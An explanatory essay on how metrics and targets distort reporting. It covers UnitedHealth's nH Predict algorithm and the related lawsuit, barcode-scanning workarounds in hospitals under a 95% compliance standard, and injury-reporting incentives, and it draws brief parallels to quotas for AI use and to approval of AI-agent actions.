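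naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay. Patients and families who are suing UnitedHealth describe how it works in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). The tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients, then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

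STAT described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, in a story reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying.

UnitedHealth Group's fullest description of the staff's role is in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) and about 122 medical directors (physicians). Coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date for reviewing a patient's case. On that date the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, and only medical directors can refuse coverage.

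### The 1% target

STAT found in internal documents that naviHealth's overall target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Former employees told STAT that staff who missed the target for their own patients risked discipline and possibly dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

A margin of 1% leaves almost no room for judgement. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. The predictions total 340 days, so the coordinator can exceed them by 3.4 days across all 20 patients. If one patient needs an extra week, that is about twice the allowance, and other patients would have to go home earlier than predicted to keep the total within the margin.

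A coordinator could meet this target only by changing when patients left, or by some hidden workaround such as describing a patient as frailer to get a longer prediction. The kind of filler MedTech's staff used would not have helped.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies a whole paragraph of the complaint in one sentence. In that paragraph, the plaintiffs allege a 1% target, an intention to limit employees' discretion and the dismissal of those who deviated. It is therefore unclear whether the company disputes that the target existed or only the plaintiffs' account of its purpose and enforcement.

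In 2021, employees complained that superiors were blocking their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays, according to STAT (2023). Several of the patients were still ill enough to need daily infusions to treat infections. "It's still happening," one employee wrote in an internal message.

Pressure to follow the algorithm had not stopped these employees from reporting failures. They said the problem was with the people who received the reports. Their complaints came before the 2023 target, so we can't tell from them whether the target made staff report more or less. STAT did not publish a count of complaints from before or after the target.

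### Why overrides are evidence about a model's errors

An override records that someone who has seen the case disagreed with the model's estimate. Suppose nH Predict estimates 17 days for each of 100 patients. Eighty of them need 17 days, but the other 20 have infections and need 24. If staff are free to depart from the estimate, their overrides for those 20 patients can reveal the error.

1. On day 15, a coordinator sees that a patient still needs daily infusions.
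2. The coordinator approves another week and records the reason.
3. The patient's record now shows a prediction of 17 days, a stay of 24 days and an infection.
4. After 20 such cases, an analyst can see that the tool is accurate for most patients but a week short for those with infections, and its developers can correct it.

Now suppose staff have to keep total days within 1% of the predictions. The predictions for the 100 patients add up to 1,700 days, so staff can allow 17 extra days, but the 20 patients with infections need 140. If nobody goes home early, two of them can stay the full extra week, and the other 18 leave on day 17. The average stay is then 17.14 days, less than 1% above the prediction. The tool looks excellent to a manager comparing predictions with stays, even though it still underestimates by a week how long patients with infections need.

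The error could also spread to later versions of the tool. In this example, the 20 patients with infections stayed an average of 17.7 days. If the developers added those stays to the database, a new version would predict about 18 days for similar patients, even though they need 24 days. The public record doesn't show whether naviHealth updated nH Predict with stays that the tool had influenced.

An override identifies a case that someone should check, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. A coordinator may be too generous, and a nursing home may profit from a longer stay. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and some patients surely do stay longer than they need to. The check should preferably use what happened to the patient afterwards. Hospital readmissions and falls at home are useful because staff can't make them match the prediction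 by changing the discharge date.

A refused request to override the prediction can be as informative as an approved one. If a manager turns down a request for seven more days, the patient's stay matches the prediction, but the request still shows that a clinician thought the prediction was wrong. A company could therefore judge its tool against the stays staff requested as well as the actual stays. This works only as long as staff keep asking, and they have good reason to stop if they expect a refusal and perhaps a reprimand.

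### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. In its February 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth Group said that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also said that coordinators set review dates by their own clinical judgement, and that since May 2023 they had not used the tool when deciding whether to authorise care in advance.

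If this is accurate, the claim that an algorithm denied care in place of doctors is wrong. But the tool could still influence coverage by affecting when a doctor looked at the case. Suppose a patient's predicted discharge is on day 17 and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. A medical director who has never seen the prediction might decide that day that the patient can go home. If the review had been on day 23, the insurer would have paid for another week. A coordinator who is judged on matching the prediction has a reason to choose the earlier date.

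A 1% target would have made nH Predict look accurate whether or not it was, so the company could not have used the match between predicted and actual stays as evidence that the tool worked. This would be true even if every denial that resulted from the early reviews was medically correct. Early reviews are not improper in themselves, and Medicare requires periodic assessments.

### What appeals can reveal

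Patients and their families have no target to meet, so their appeals might reveal errors that staff could not act on. A patient whose coverage is about to end can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions for Medicare. If the organization finds the patient still needs care, it can restore coverage.

The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal and that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before federal administrative judges. They also claim the model has a "90% error rate", a figure that spread widely online. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this figure comes from the share of challenged denials that were eventually reversed.

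At the alleged rates, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range because patients choose which denials to appeal, which statisticians call a selection problem.

The table shows three error rates that would each produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, assuming that reviewers always reach the right answer.

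| Share of the 10,000 denials that were wrong | Wrong denials appealed | Correct denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 of 9,000 (0.20%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.20%) |
| 50% | 18 of 5,000 (0.36%) | 2 of 5,000 (0.04%) |
| 10% | 18 of 1,000 (1.80%) | 2 of 9,000 (0.02%) |

More generally, if patients are *r* times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a correct one, the error rate is 9 / (9 + *r*). This equals 90% only if patients appeal wrong and correct denials equally often (*r* = 1). Patients with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would put the error rate below 90%. But the patients most harmed by wrong denials may be too ill to appeal, and if this effect were strong enough, the error rate would be above 90%.

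Both of the plaintiffs' figures are also poorly supported. They took the 0.2% from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. They cited no source for the reversal rate and alleged it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth denies both allegations.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, gives better figures. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to authorise care in advance that year, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all their denials, in full or in part. These figures are a much firmer basis for criticism than the 90% figure, but they cover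 every Medicare Advantage insurer and every kind of care, and they concern permission to begin treatment rather than decisions to end a nursing-home stay.

KFF's figures also suggest that many patients who never appealed their denials would have won. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet the success rate in 2024 was similar to that of previous years, according to the American Hospital Association's summary *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). If patients had already been appealing nearly all the wrong denials, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the mix of treatments and patients may have changed over the same years.

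Even a successful appeal doesn't prove that nH Predict made an error. The tool predicts a length of stay, and a doctor may have refused coverage for some other reason. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach an administrative judge. If so, some reversals show only that the company chose not to defend the denial.

A failed appeal also does not prove that the denial was right. The plaintiffs describe the case of Glennette Kell, who was in a nursing facility after emergency leg surgery. An independent reviewer restored her coverage on 27 September 2023, but UnitedHealth had sent a second denial the day before. When she appealed again in October, the same reviewing body ruled against her, although according to the complaint she still could not walk. In a table of appeals, her case would count as one error and one correct decision within two weeks. Several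 other plaintiffs also lost their appeals, but this is weak evidence of the usual success rate because people who win have less reason to sue.

Appeals are also a poor way to tell a developer what to fix. A reviewer can restore one patient's coverage but cannot change the tool. The plaintiffs allege that patients and doctors who asked for their nH Predict reports were told the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, a family could argue that the patient needed more care but could not point out that the prediction had overlooked, for example, an infection.

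An insurer could avoid the selection problem by asking independent physicians to review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. If they judged 60 out of 200 to be wrong, the estimated error rate among such denials would be 30%, plus or minus about six percentage points. To measure the tool's own errors, the physicians could review a random sample of its predictions, including those for patients whose coverage ended without dispute.

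### The Lokken lawsuit

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022, when he was 91. UnitedHealth paid for his rehabilitation from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying more days in the facility were not medically necessary. His family appealed without success and, according to the complaint, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. They and others filed the lawsuit in November 2023.

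In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. Both rest on UnitedHealth's statement in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

The most important ruling since then is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins signed on 9 March. It requires UnitedHealth to produce its documents and communications analysing or discussing nH Predict, along with those of its internal AI Review Board about oversight of the tool. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. It does not have to produce the tool's source code or underlying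 data.

The personnel records could show whether managers enforced the 1% target. The AI Review Board's papers could show whether the people overseeing nH Predict heard that staff were asking for longer stays and being refused. If the board saw only how closely stays matched predictions, it was relying on a measure that the target had made uninformative.

Elkins also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suspicious, but UnitedHealth started using the tool and naviHealth's reviewers at the same time, so the tool may not have caused it.

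UnitedHealth asked for more time to produce the records, and the court initially moved the deadline from 30 March to 29 April, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The case is still at an early stage. In August, UnitedHealth Group told the court in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) that neither side had questioned any witnesses about the facts under oath. The two sides had also not yet argued over whether the plaintiffs may represent everyone whose care UnitedHealth allegedly cut off in this way.

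The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. When posts presenting the lawsuit as breaking news spread later that month, Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, pointed out that the lawsuit was almost three years old. The court had not ruled on whether nH Predict replaced physicians, and it can decide the two remaining claims without determining how often the tool's predictions were wrong.

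## Hospital barcode scanning: a compliance target and the workarounds it hid

A care coordinator at naviHealth who disagreed with the algorithm had to ask for more days, and the request left a record. A hospital nurse can bypass a barcode scanner without leaving such a record by making the computer log a safety check that never took place. US hospitals now have a published target for how often nurses should scan, and some of these workarounds raise a hospital's score on it.

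### The check at the bedside

Barcode medication administration is a check that nurses make just before giving a drug. According to the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the medicine's barcode. Software compares both with the patient's orders and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. The nurse can correct the mistake or override the warning and record a reason. Nurses can also override when a barcode won't scan.

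There is good evidence that scanning prevents errors. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied an academic medical centre that introduced scanning together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the new system. Excluding timing errors, nurses made errors in 11.5% of cases without the system and 6.8% with it. Potentially harmful errors fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Because observers counted the errors, a drop in staff reporting can't explain the improvement, but the electronic record may account for some of it.

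*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration* describes a hospital that introduced barcode scanning and automated dispensing together. Errors fell from 19.5% to 15.8% of doses, and potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. After the change, nurses made errors with 13.0% of the drugs they scanned and 19.5% of those they didn't, and every potentially harmful error involved an unscanned drug. These rates imply that nurses scanned a little over half of the doses. If scanning alone explains the difference, raising that share to 95% would cut the error rate to about 13.3%. A hospital therefore has good reason to want more scanning, although the gain could be smaller because drugs that are hard to scan may also be easy to get wrong.

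### Fifteen ways around the scanner

For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied a 470-bed teaching hospital in the Midwest and four hospitals in one East Coast system between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the scanners and helped map how the process could fail. They analysed a month of override records from the East Coast hospitals.

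Researchers found 15 types of workaround to barcode scanning in hospitals. Some nurses gave a drug without scanning it, or recorded a dose as taken before the patient had swallowed it. Others scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package in a dose, so the scanner would miss a tablet of the wrong strength in another package. Some muted the alarms to let patients sleep.

Koppel and colleagues traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes, many of them faults in the equipment or in how the hospital had organised the work. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, computer carts didn't fit into patients' rooms, and patients chewed their wristbands. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding nurses to scan them.

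Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. Koppel and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure how common workarounds were, because many workarounds never trigger an override.

Some of the recorded reasons were also more useful than others. Of about 6,000 patient overrides, 3,631 concerned a missing or unreadable wristband, which gives a hospital an obvious place to start. But for 24,620 of the nearly 32,000 medication overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan. The fault could have been in the label, the scanner or something else.

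### The copied wristband

Some nurses scanned a spare copy of the patient's wristband instead of the one on the patient's arm. Koppel and colleagues found copies on doorjambs, supply closets, clipboards and scanners. Some nurses carried them on belt rings or wore several on a sleeve.

Convenience was only part of the reason nurses used workarounds. A nurse giving insulin might have to carry the vial from the refrigerator to a scanner on a cart, take it back, and then walk to the patient. Keeping a copy of the patient's wristband near the refrigerator saves some of that walking. Drug Topics' *Bar-code shortcuts lead to gaps in patient safety* describes a ward where three night-shift nurses had called in sick. The remaining nurses made substitute patient barcodes and scanned them all before entering any rooms.

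Suppose a nurse has copies of two patients' wristbands, Adams's and Brown's. In the medication room, she scans Adams's copy and his blood thinner, and the software confirms that the drug matches his order. She does the same with Brown's antibiotic and carries both drugs out in cups on one tray. If she then gives Brown the blood thinner, the software can't warn her, because it has already recorded that Adams received it. Scanning the drug and Brown's own wristband at his bedside would catch the mistake.

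With a copied wristband, the software still checks that someone ordered the drug for Adams. The scan no longer confirms that the person in the bed is Adams, but the hospital's log still shows two successful checks.

### Open and hidden workarounds

An open workaround leaves a sign that the normal process failed. A hidden one leaves the same record as a correctly completed check.

| What the nurse does | What the log shows | What a manager can learn from it |
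|---|---|---|
| Overrides because the wristband is torn, and says so | No patient scan, with a reason | Wristbands need replacing |
| Overrides and picks the first reason on the list | A missing scan, with a reason that may be false | Something failed, but perhaps not what |
| Scans a copied wristband in the medication room | Patient and drug both scanned | Nothing |
| Scans one package four times for a four-tablet dose | A complete dose | Little, unless someone examines the individual scans |

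Managers can act on workarounds that staff don't hide. Relias Media's *Staff Workarounds Pose Medication Error Risk* describes a health system that noticed scanning problems were concentrated in certain patient rooms. The rooms had little or no internet connection, so the health system extended its coverage. If nurses there had carried copied wristbands to a corridor with a good signal, the health system might never have noticed the pattern.

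A workaround can leave the patient unprotected even when it is visible in the scanning log. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), observers watched nurses give 5,793 doses in Dutch hospitals. About two thirds of the doses involved a workaround. The most common was not scanning at all, which a log can reveal. After adjusting for other factors, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. Part of this increase may be because conditions such as a chaotic shift produce both workarounds and errors. Most of the errors were missed doses.

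*Implement Strategies to Prevent Persistent Medication Errors and Hazards* (2024), by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, describes a death that shows how a visible scanning failure can become hidden. A nurse was supposed to give a patient Suprep, a drink that empties the bowel before a colonoscopy, but had picked up NaturaLyte, an acid concentrate for dialysis machines. The container wouldn't scan after several tries, so the nurse called the pharmacy, as a hospital would want. A pharmacist sent up a Suprep barcode label without looking at the container. The nurse scanned the patient's armband and the new label, then gave the patient the NaturaLyte. The patient died the next morning.

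The failed scan was the only warning that the nurse had the wrong product. The nurse reported it, but the pharmacist treated it as a labelling problem and supplied a workaround that cleared the warning. ISMP does not connect the death to a scanning target, but any hospital that counts successful scans would have counted the scan made with the workaround.

Staff may be well aware of workarounds that don't appear in the log. Koppel and colleagues describe them as "hiding in plain sight" because staff often reported them, committees discussed them and vendors knew about many of them. A manager who talks to nurses may therefore learn about copied wristbands that a compliance report would not show.

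### The 95% standard

The Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit that rates hospitals' safety, set a national standard for scanning and briefed hospitals on it in *Leapfrog Hospital Survey Town Hall Call on Section 8* (2016), a decade after Koppel's fieldwork ended. The standard therefore didn't create the workarounds Koppel found, though it may have given hospitals a new reason to tolerate or conceal them.

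To meet the current standard in full, a hospital must satisfy four requirements:

- It uses scanning in all the relevant types of unit, including intensive care and labour and delivery.
- Nurses scan both the patient and the medication in 95% of bedside administrations in those units.
- The software gives five kinds of warning or prompt, such as for a wrong patient or a wrong dose.
- The hospital has at least six of eight measures to prevent workarounds.

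A hospital that meets three of the four still receives the second-highest rating, "Considerable Achievement".

Hospitals take the 95% figure from their scanning systems' reports, and Leapfrog Group (2026) counts only medicines that have a barcode. This is fair to nurses, who can't scan medicines without one. But it also lets a hospital buy more medicines without barcodes and keep the same score.

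Suppose that nurses on a ward give 1,000 barcoded doses in a month and openly override the scan for 80 of them, all insulin, because the refrigerator is too far from the scanner. The ward scores 92%. If the hospital buys a second scanner for the refrigerator, the score rises and patients are safer. Nurses could instead use copied wristbands for 30 of those doses, which costs nothing and needs nobody's approval. The score would then reach 95%, and the remaining 50 overrides would no longer look urgent.

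Leapfrog's eight measures partly guard against this. They include spare equipment, a help desk, a committee that reviews scanning data, and direct observation of nurses as they scan. Another is telling staff when the hospital has fixed a problem that led to a workaround, which gives nurses a reason to report the next problem.

Two of the eight measures concern projects to improve scanning. Under the Leapfrog Group's (2026) scoring rules, a hospital that reaches 95% in every applicable unit gets credit for both without running a project. If copied wristbands helped it reach 95%, it can skip work that might have uncovered them. It then needs only four of the other six measures, so it could meet the standard without ever watching a nurse scan. Making observation compulsory would be an obvious improvement, particularly for hospitals with very high scores.

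### What happened as scanning rates rose

The share of graded hospitals that met the scanning standard rose from 47% in 2018 to 93% in 2025, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*, but the standard also became easier in some respects. According to the Leapfrog Group, an earlier version had the same 95% threshold but required seven kinds of decision support instead of five, and all five anti-workaround measures then on its list.

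The increase doesn't show how many of the extra scans were done at the bedside. None of the studies described here counted hidden workarounds before and after a hospital adopted the target, so the claim that the target increased hidden workarounds is an inference from the incentive.

Some hospitals have applied the target to individual nurses. Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025), in *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, describe a project at Regions Hospital that aimed for every nurse to scan both barcodes at least 95% of the time. The unit posted each nurse's rate publicly, explained the purpose of scanning at staff meetings and introduced smartphones that could scan. The share of nurses who met the goal rose from 33–58% in the first three months of 2024 to 83% in September.

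The smartphones probably made real scanning easier, since Koppel and colleagues identified bulky equipment as one cause of workarounds. The public list could have encouraged either more scanning or better concealment. Thielges and colleagues give no data on medication errors or workarounds, so we can't tell which happened from their results. Observing a few shifts before and after the project would have helped.

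Feedback doesn't always push nurses to reach the target by any means, including faking scans. In *Raising the barcode* (2024), researchers gave feedback to nurses on five hospital wards, and the average scanning rate rose from 15% to 38% in 18 weeks. Most of the improvement came in the first six weeks, and the rate remained far below the researchers' goal of 95%. If faking scans were easy and the feedback had made nurses desperate to look good, the rate should have risen much further.

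Another hospital caught staff copying barcodes while it was pursuing a 97% scanning goal. According to its account in American Nurse, it gave everyone who administers medication a red badge with a black barcode, which doesn't photocopy. It later reported scanning rates of 98% for medications and 99.7% for patients. The account shows that a hospital can find and block a hidden workaround, but it doesn't show whether the goal caused the copying. The new badges also wouldn't stop anyone from copying a patient's wristband.

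Some hospital staff still use hidden workarounds. In March 2026 ISMP invited hospitals to answer a survey about its safety recommendations, and 93 people responded. ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026) reports that 76% said their hospital fully followed the advice to review scanning data regularly, but only 53% said the same of steps to stop "proxy" scanning, in which staff scan a barcode that isn't on the actual product or patient. One respondent mentioned nurses using barcode images they had found online. Respondents also said it was hard to detect scans made after the patient had taken the drug.

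Even the open workarounds were sometimes misleading. Respondents said nurses often chose the first override reason on the list, "barcode scanner broken", so the pharmacy didn't hear about faulty barcodes. One hospital had more success with a group chat where staff posted pictures of barcodes that wouldn't scan. A picture takes seconds to send and helps the pharmacy see what is wrong.

### From scanners to AI agents

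In AI-assisted work, the nearest equivalent to a barcode scan is the approval an agent requests before it acts, as Amazon's Kiro does by default. A company could set a target for the share of an agent's actions that a person approves, but an engineer who clicks "approve" without reading the command would leave the same record as one who had studied it. The company would learn more by watching some engineers work, or by planting a few harmless but obviously wrong commands and counting how many the engineers reject.

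A target for scanning is much easier to justify than a target for using AI, because scanning has a correct procedure. Nurses should scan every barcoded dose at the bedside, apart from emergencies and a few other exceptions, and a nurse who skips a scan has usually given up a safeguard. A genuine rate of 95% is therefore better than a genuine rate of 80%. But nobody knows what share of an accountant's work an AI agent should do. It might be best for the agent to do most of the letters and none of the tax tables, and that could change with its next version. An accountant who doesn't use the agent may therefore be showing good judgement.

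Scanning is also a way of checking work, whereas an AI agent produces work that someone has to check. The benefits that Poon and colleagues found support targets for checks known to catch errors, such as testing an agent's code before release, but not a quota of 200 queries a month.

Errors are also easier to count in hospitals than at most employers that use AI. An observer with the patient's orders can see whether a nurse has given the wrong drug, so researchers can count errors without relying on the nurse to report them. To find a wrong clause in an AI-drafted contract, a reviewer may have to redo much of the lawyer's work. An employer could pay to have a small random sample of contracts checked this way, but for the rest it would depend on what staff chose to report.

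## Injury bonuses, hospital errors and air traffic control: how rewards and penalties change reporting

Hospital staff leave much of the harm done to patients unrecorded, even when nobody rewards them for a low count. Reviewers for the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined the medical records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reports or other monitoring had captured each event. The hospitals had missed about half, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025).

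Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals gave information on 266 of the events. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether the other 16% had been captured.

### Harm that staff didn't think of as harm

The hospitals hardly mentioned fear of blame when explaining why events went unreported. For 46% of the missed events, staff didn't consider the event harmful, often because it was a known complication or side effect, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. For another 20%, they couldn't separate the event from the patient's illness. But the hospitals gave these explanations in 2023, five years after the events, and a nurse who had kept quiet out of fear was unlikely to have filled in the survey.

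People who use AI may also come to see its failures as normal. An employee who expects chatbots to invent a citation occasionally will correct one without thinking it worth reporting.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* comes closer to measuring under-reporting. Among patients discharged in October 2008, incident reports captured only 14% of harm events. Hospital administrators said that staff had not seen 61% of the events as reportable, and that staff usually reported events like the other 25% but had not done so this time. Staff therefore reported a little over a third of the events they would normally have reported (14% out of 39%), though they may not have noticed every event in the unreported 25%.

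The share of events that hospitals missed fell from 86% in the earlier study to 49% in the later one. This doesn't show that staff became much more willing to report, because the earlier figure covers only incident reports, while the later one also includes other kinds of monitoring. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%), neither of which depends on staff choosing to report a problem.

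Hospitals also did little with many of the events they captured. They had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events that inspectors had enough information to follow up, and had made safety improvements after 11. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to outside bodies, but hospitals reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). The office thinks confusion about the rules probably contributed.

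### Bonuses for low injury counts

Some employers pay workers for having few injuries, which rewards silence about problems much more directly than an AI usage target does. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had "rate-based" schemes, which reward low injury counts, and 14% had "behaviour-based" schemes, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard.

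Suppose an employer promises each of ten team members $100 if nobody on the team reports an injury that year. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses the $100, and so do the other nine. The US Government Accountability Office interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, and several said that schemes that reward low injury rates may discourage reporting, especially of minor injuries that are easy to hide. They thought the risk was greater when colleagues' rewards were also at stake.

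Little research supports this opinion. GAO found six studies of incentive schemes published between 2001 and 2011, and only two looked at reporting. One surveyed nurses in two states and found that rate-based schemes had no effect on reporting. The other found no effect from behaviour-based schemes. Both relied on workers' perceptions of reporting rather than counts of unreported injuries. Three of the other four found that incentive schemes reduced injury rates, but injury rates also fall when workers stop reporting injuries.

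Better evidence is hard to get, according to GAO's experts, because researchers usually can't see workers' medical records and so can't identify those who were hurt but didn't report it. The lack of a proven effect is therefore only weak evidence that the bonuses are harmless.

The evidence is slightly better for one kind of penalty, drug testing after accidents. GAO cites a study of a large retail chain which found that such testing may discourage workers from reporting minor injuries that are easy to hide. More than half of US manufacturers had such a policy. A worker can hide a sore back but not a broken leg, so if reports of minor injuries fall sharply and reports of serious ones don't, workers may be hiding the minor ones.

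Some workers say that incentives have kept them from reporting injuries. ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported* describes a survey of 135 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, 27% of whom had not reported a work injury at some point in their careers. Fear of losing a safety incentive was among the reasons. However, this group was only about 36 people, and 72% of them agreed that their injuries had been too small to report.

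An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. GAO notes that the refinery tied bonuses to low injury rates and that an independent panel later found workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The bonuses may not have caused that fear. The panel also concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its refining processes were safe. Most workplace injuries are from incidents such as falls and cuts, so a refinery can have few of them and still be at risk of an explosion. A company could make a similar mistake with AI if it treated a low number of user complaints as proof that its agents couldn't cause an outage.

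### Injuries that workers reported and employers didn't

Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University, has studied under-reporting of accidents for many years. On its web page, her research group distinguishes two stages at which an injury can drop out of the statistics. A worker may not tell the employer, or the employer may not report it to the regulator.

*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors with medical data from their shared insurance scheme, which provided an independent count that most studies lack. The contractors all worked on one large construction site in the north-western United States, and the site's owner had arranged the insurance. They logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year and left out another 10.90 that they should have logged, or about 78% of the total.

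The researchers also surveyed 1,390 of the contractors' employees about how seriously their company seemed to take safety (its "safety climate"). Companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of the injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. The injuries were in the insurance data, so many of the workers had presumably told someone, and employers must have left out at least some of the injuries when they filled in the logs. The study didn't test bonuses, and companies with a poor safety climate may differ from the others in many ways.

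A later study by Probst, which the security company CybSafe summarises, used survey data from 1,238 employees in 33 organisations. The way supervisors enforced safety rules predicted how many accidents employees left unreported, but this link was weaker in organisations with a good safety climate. This suggests that a target for using AI could also affect reporting differently under different managers, even within one company.

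### What the safety regulator allows

The US workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), uses employers' injury records to decide which sites to inspect, so it has its own reasons to worry about unreported injuries. In 2012, GAO advised it to give clearer guidance on incentive schemes. OSHA pointed to a memo it had sent staff that March about policies that discriminate against workers who report injuries, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says*. OSHA also suggested rewarding workers for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses, as Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) reports.

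In 2016 OSHA issued a rule that bars employers from retaliating against workers who report injuries and from using reporting procedures that would deter a reasonable employee from reporting. In explaining the rule, OSHA warned that withholding a bonus because a worker reported an injury could count as retaliation. It softened its position in an October 2018 memo, saying that employers could reward low injury rates if they took adequate precautions against discouraging reports. Its examples of precautions included rewarding workers who identify unsafe conditions and checking how willing employees are to report.

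The 2018 memo also warned that telling employees they are free to report may not be enough when they stand to lose a substantial reward. The same doubt applies to MedTech's AI policy, which encouraged honest feedback but threatened fines for missing the quota.

### When better managers have more errors on record

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors. Across eight units, researchers instead detected more errors in those whose members thought highly of their nurse manager. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

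Edmondson asked a second researcher to observe the units and interview their staff, without telling him her findings or suspicions. In the two units with the most recorded errors, nurses described mistakes as normal things to document. In units with more punitive managers, staff had learned to expect blame. A nurse in one of these units said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad," according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

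Suppose nurses on one ward make 20 errors in a month and report 15, while nurses on another make 40 and report 4. The second ward has twice as many errors but looks nearly four times as safe. A hospital that gave its safety prize to the ward with the fewest reported errors would reward the less safe ward.

Edmondson studied only eight units and could not count all the errors that nurses made. Chang and Mark (2010), in *Effects of Learning Climate and Registered Nurse Staffing on Medication Errors*, by contrast, found more reported errors in units with a negative learning climate. Both results could be correct, because bad communication can cause errors as well as hide them, and the number of reports depends on which effect is larger.

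A rise in reported errors is good news if people are revealing more of their errors without making more. To find out, a hospital could have reviewers look for errors in 100 randomly chosen patient records each month. If staff reports rise from 10 to 30 a month while the reviewers keep finding about five errors, staff are probably being more open about their errors.

Outsiders who see only the rising number of reports may still take it as bad news. When US air traffic control began collecting better data on its errors, people outside the agency were alarmed at first, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Incident Reporting Systems*.

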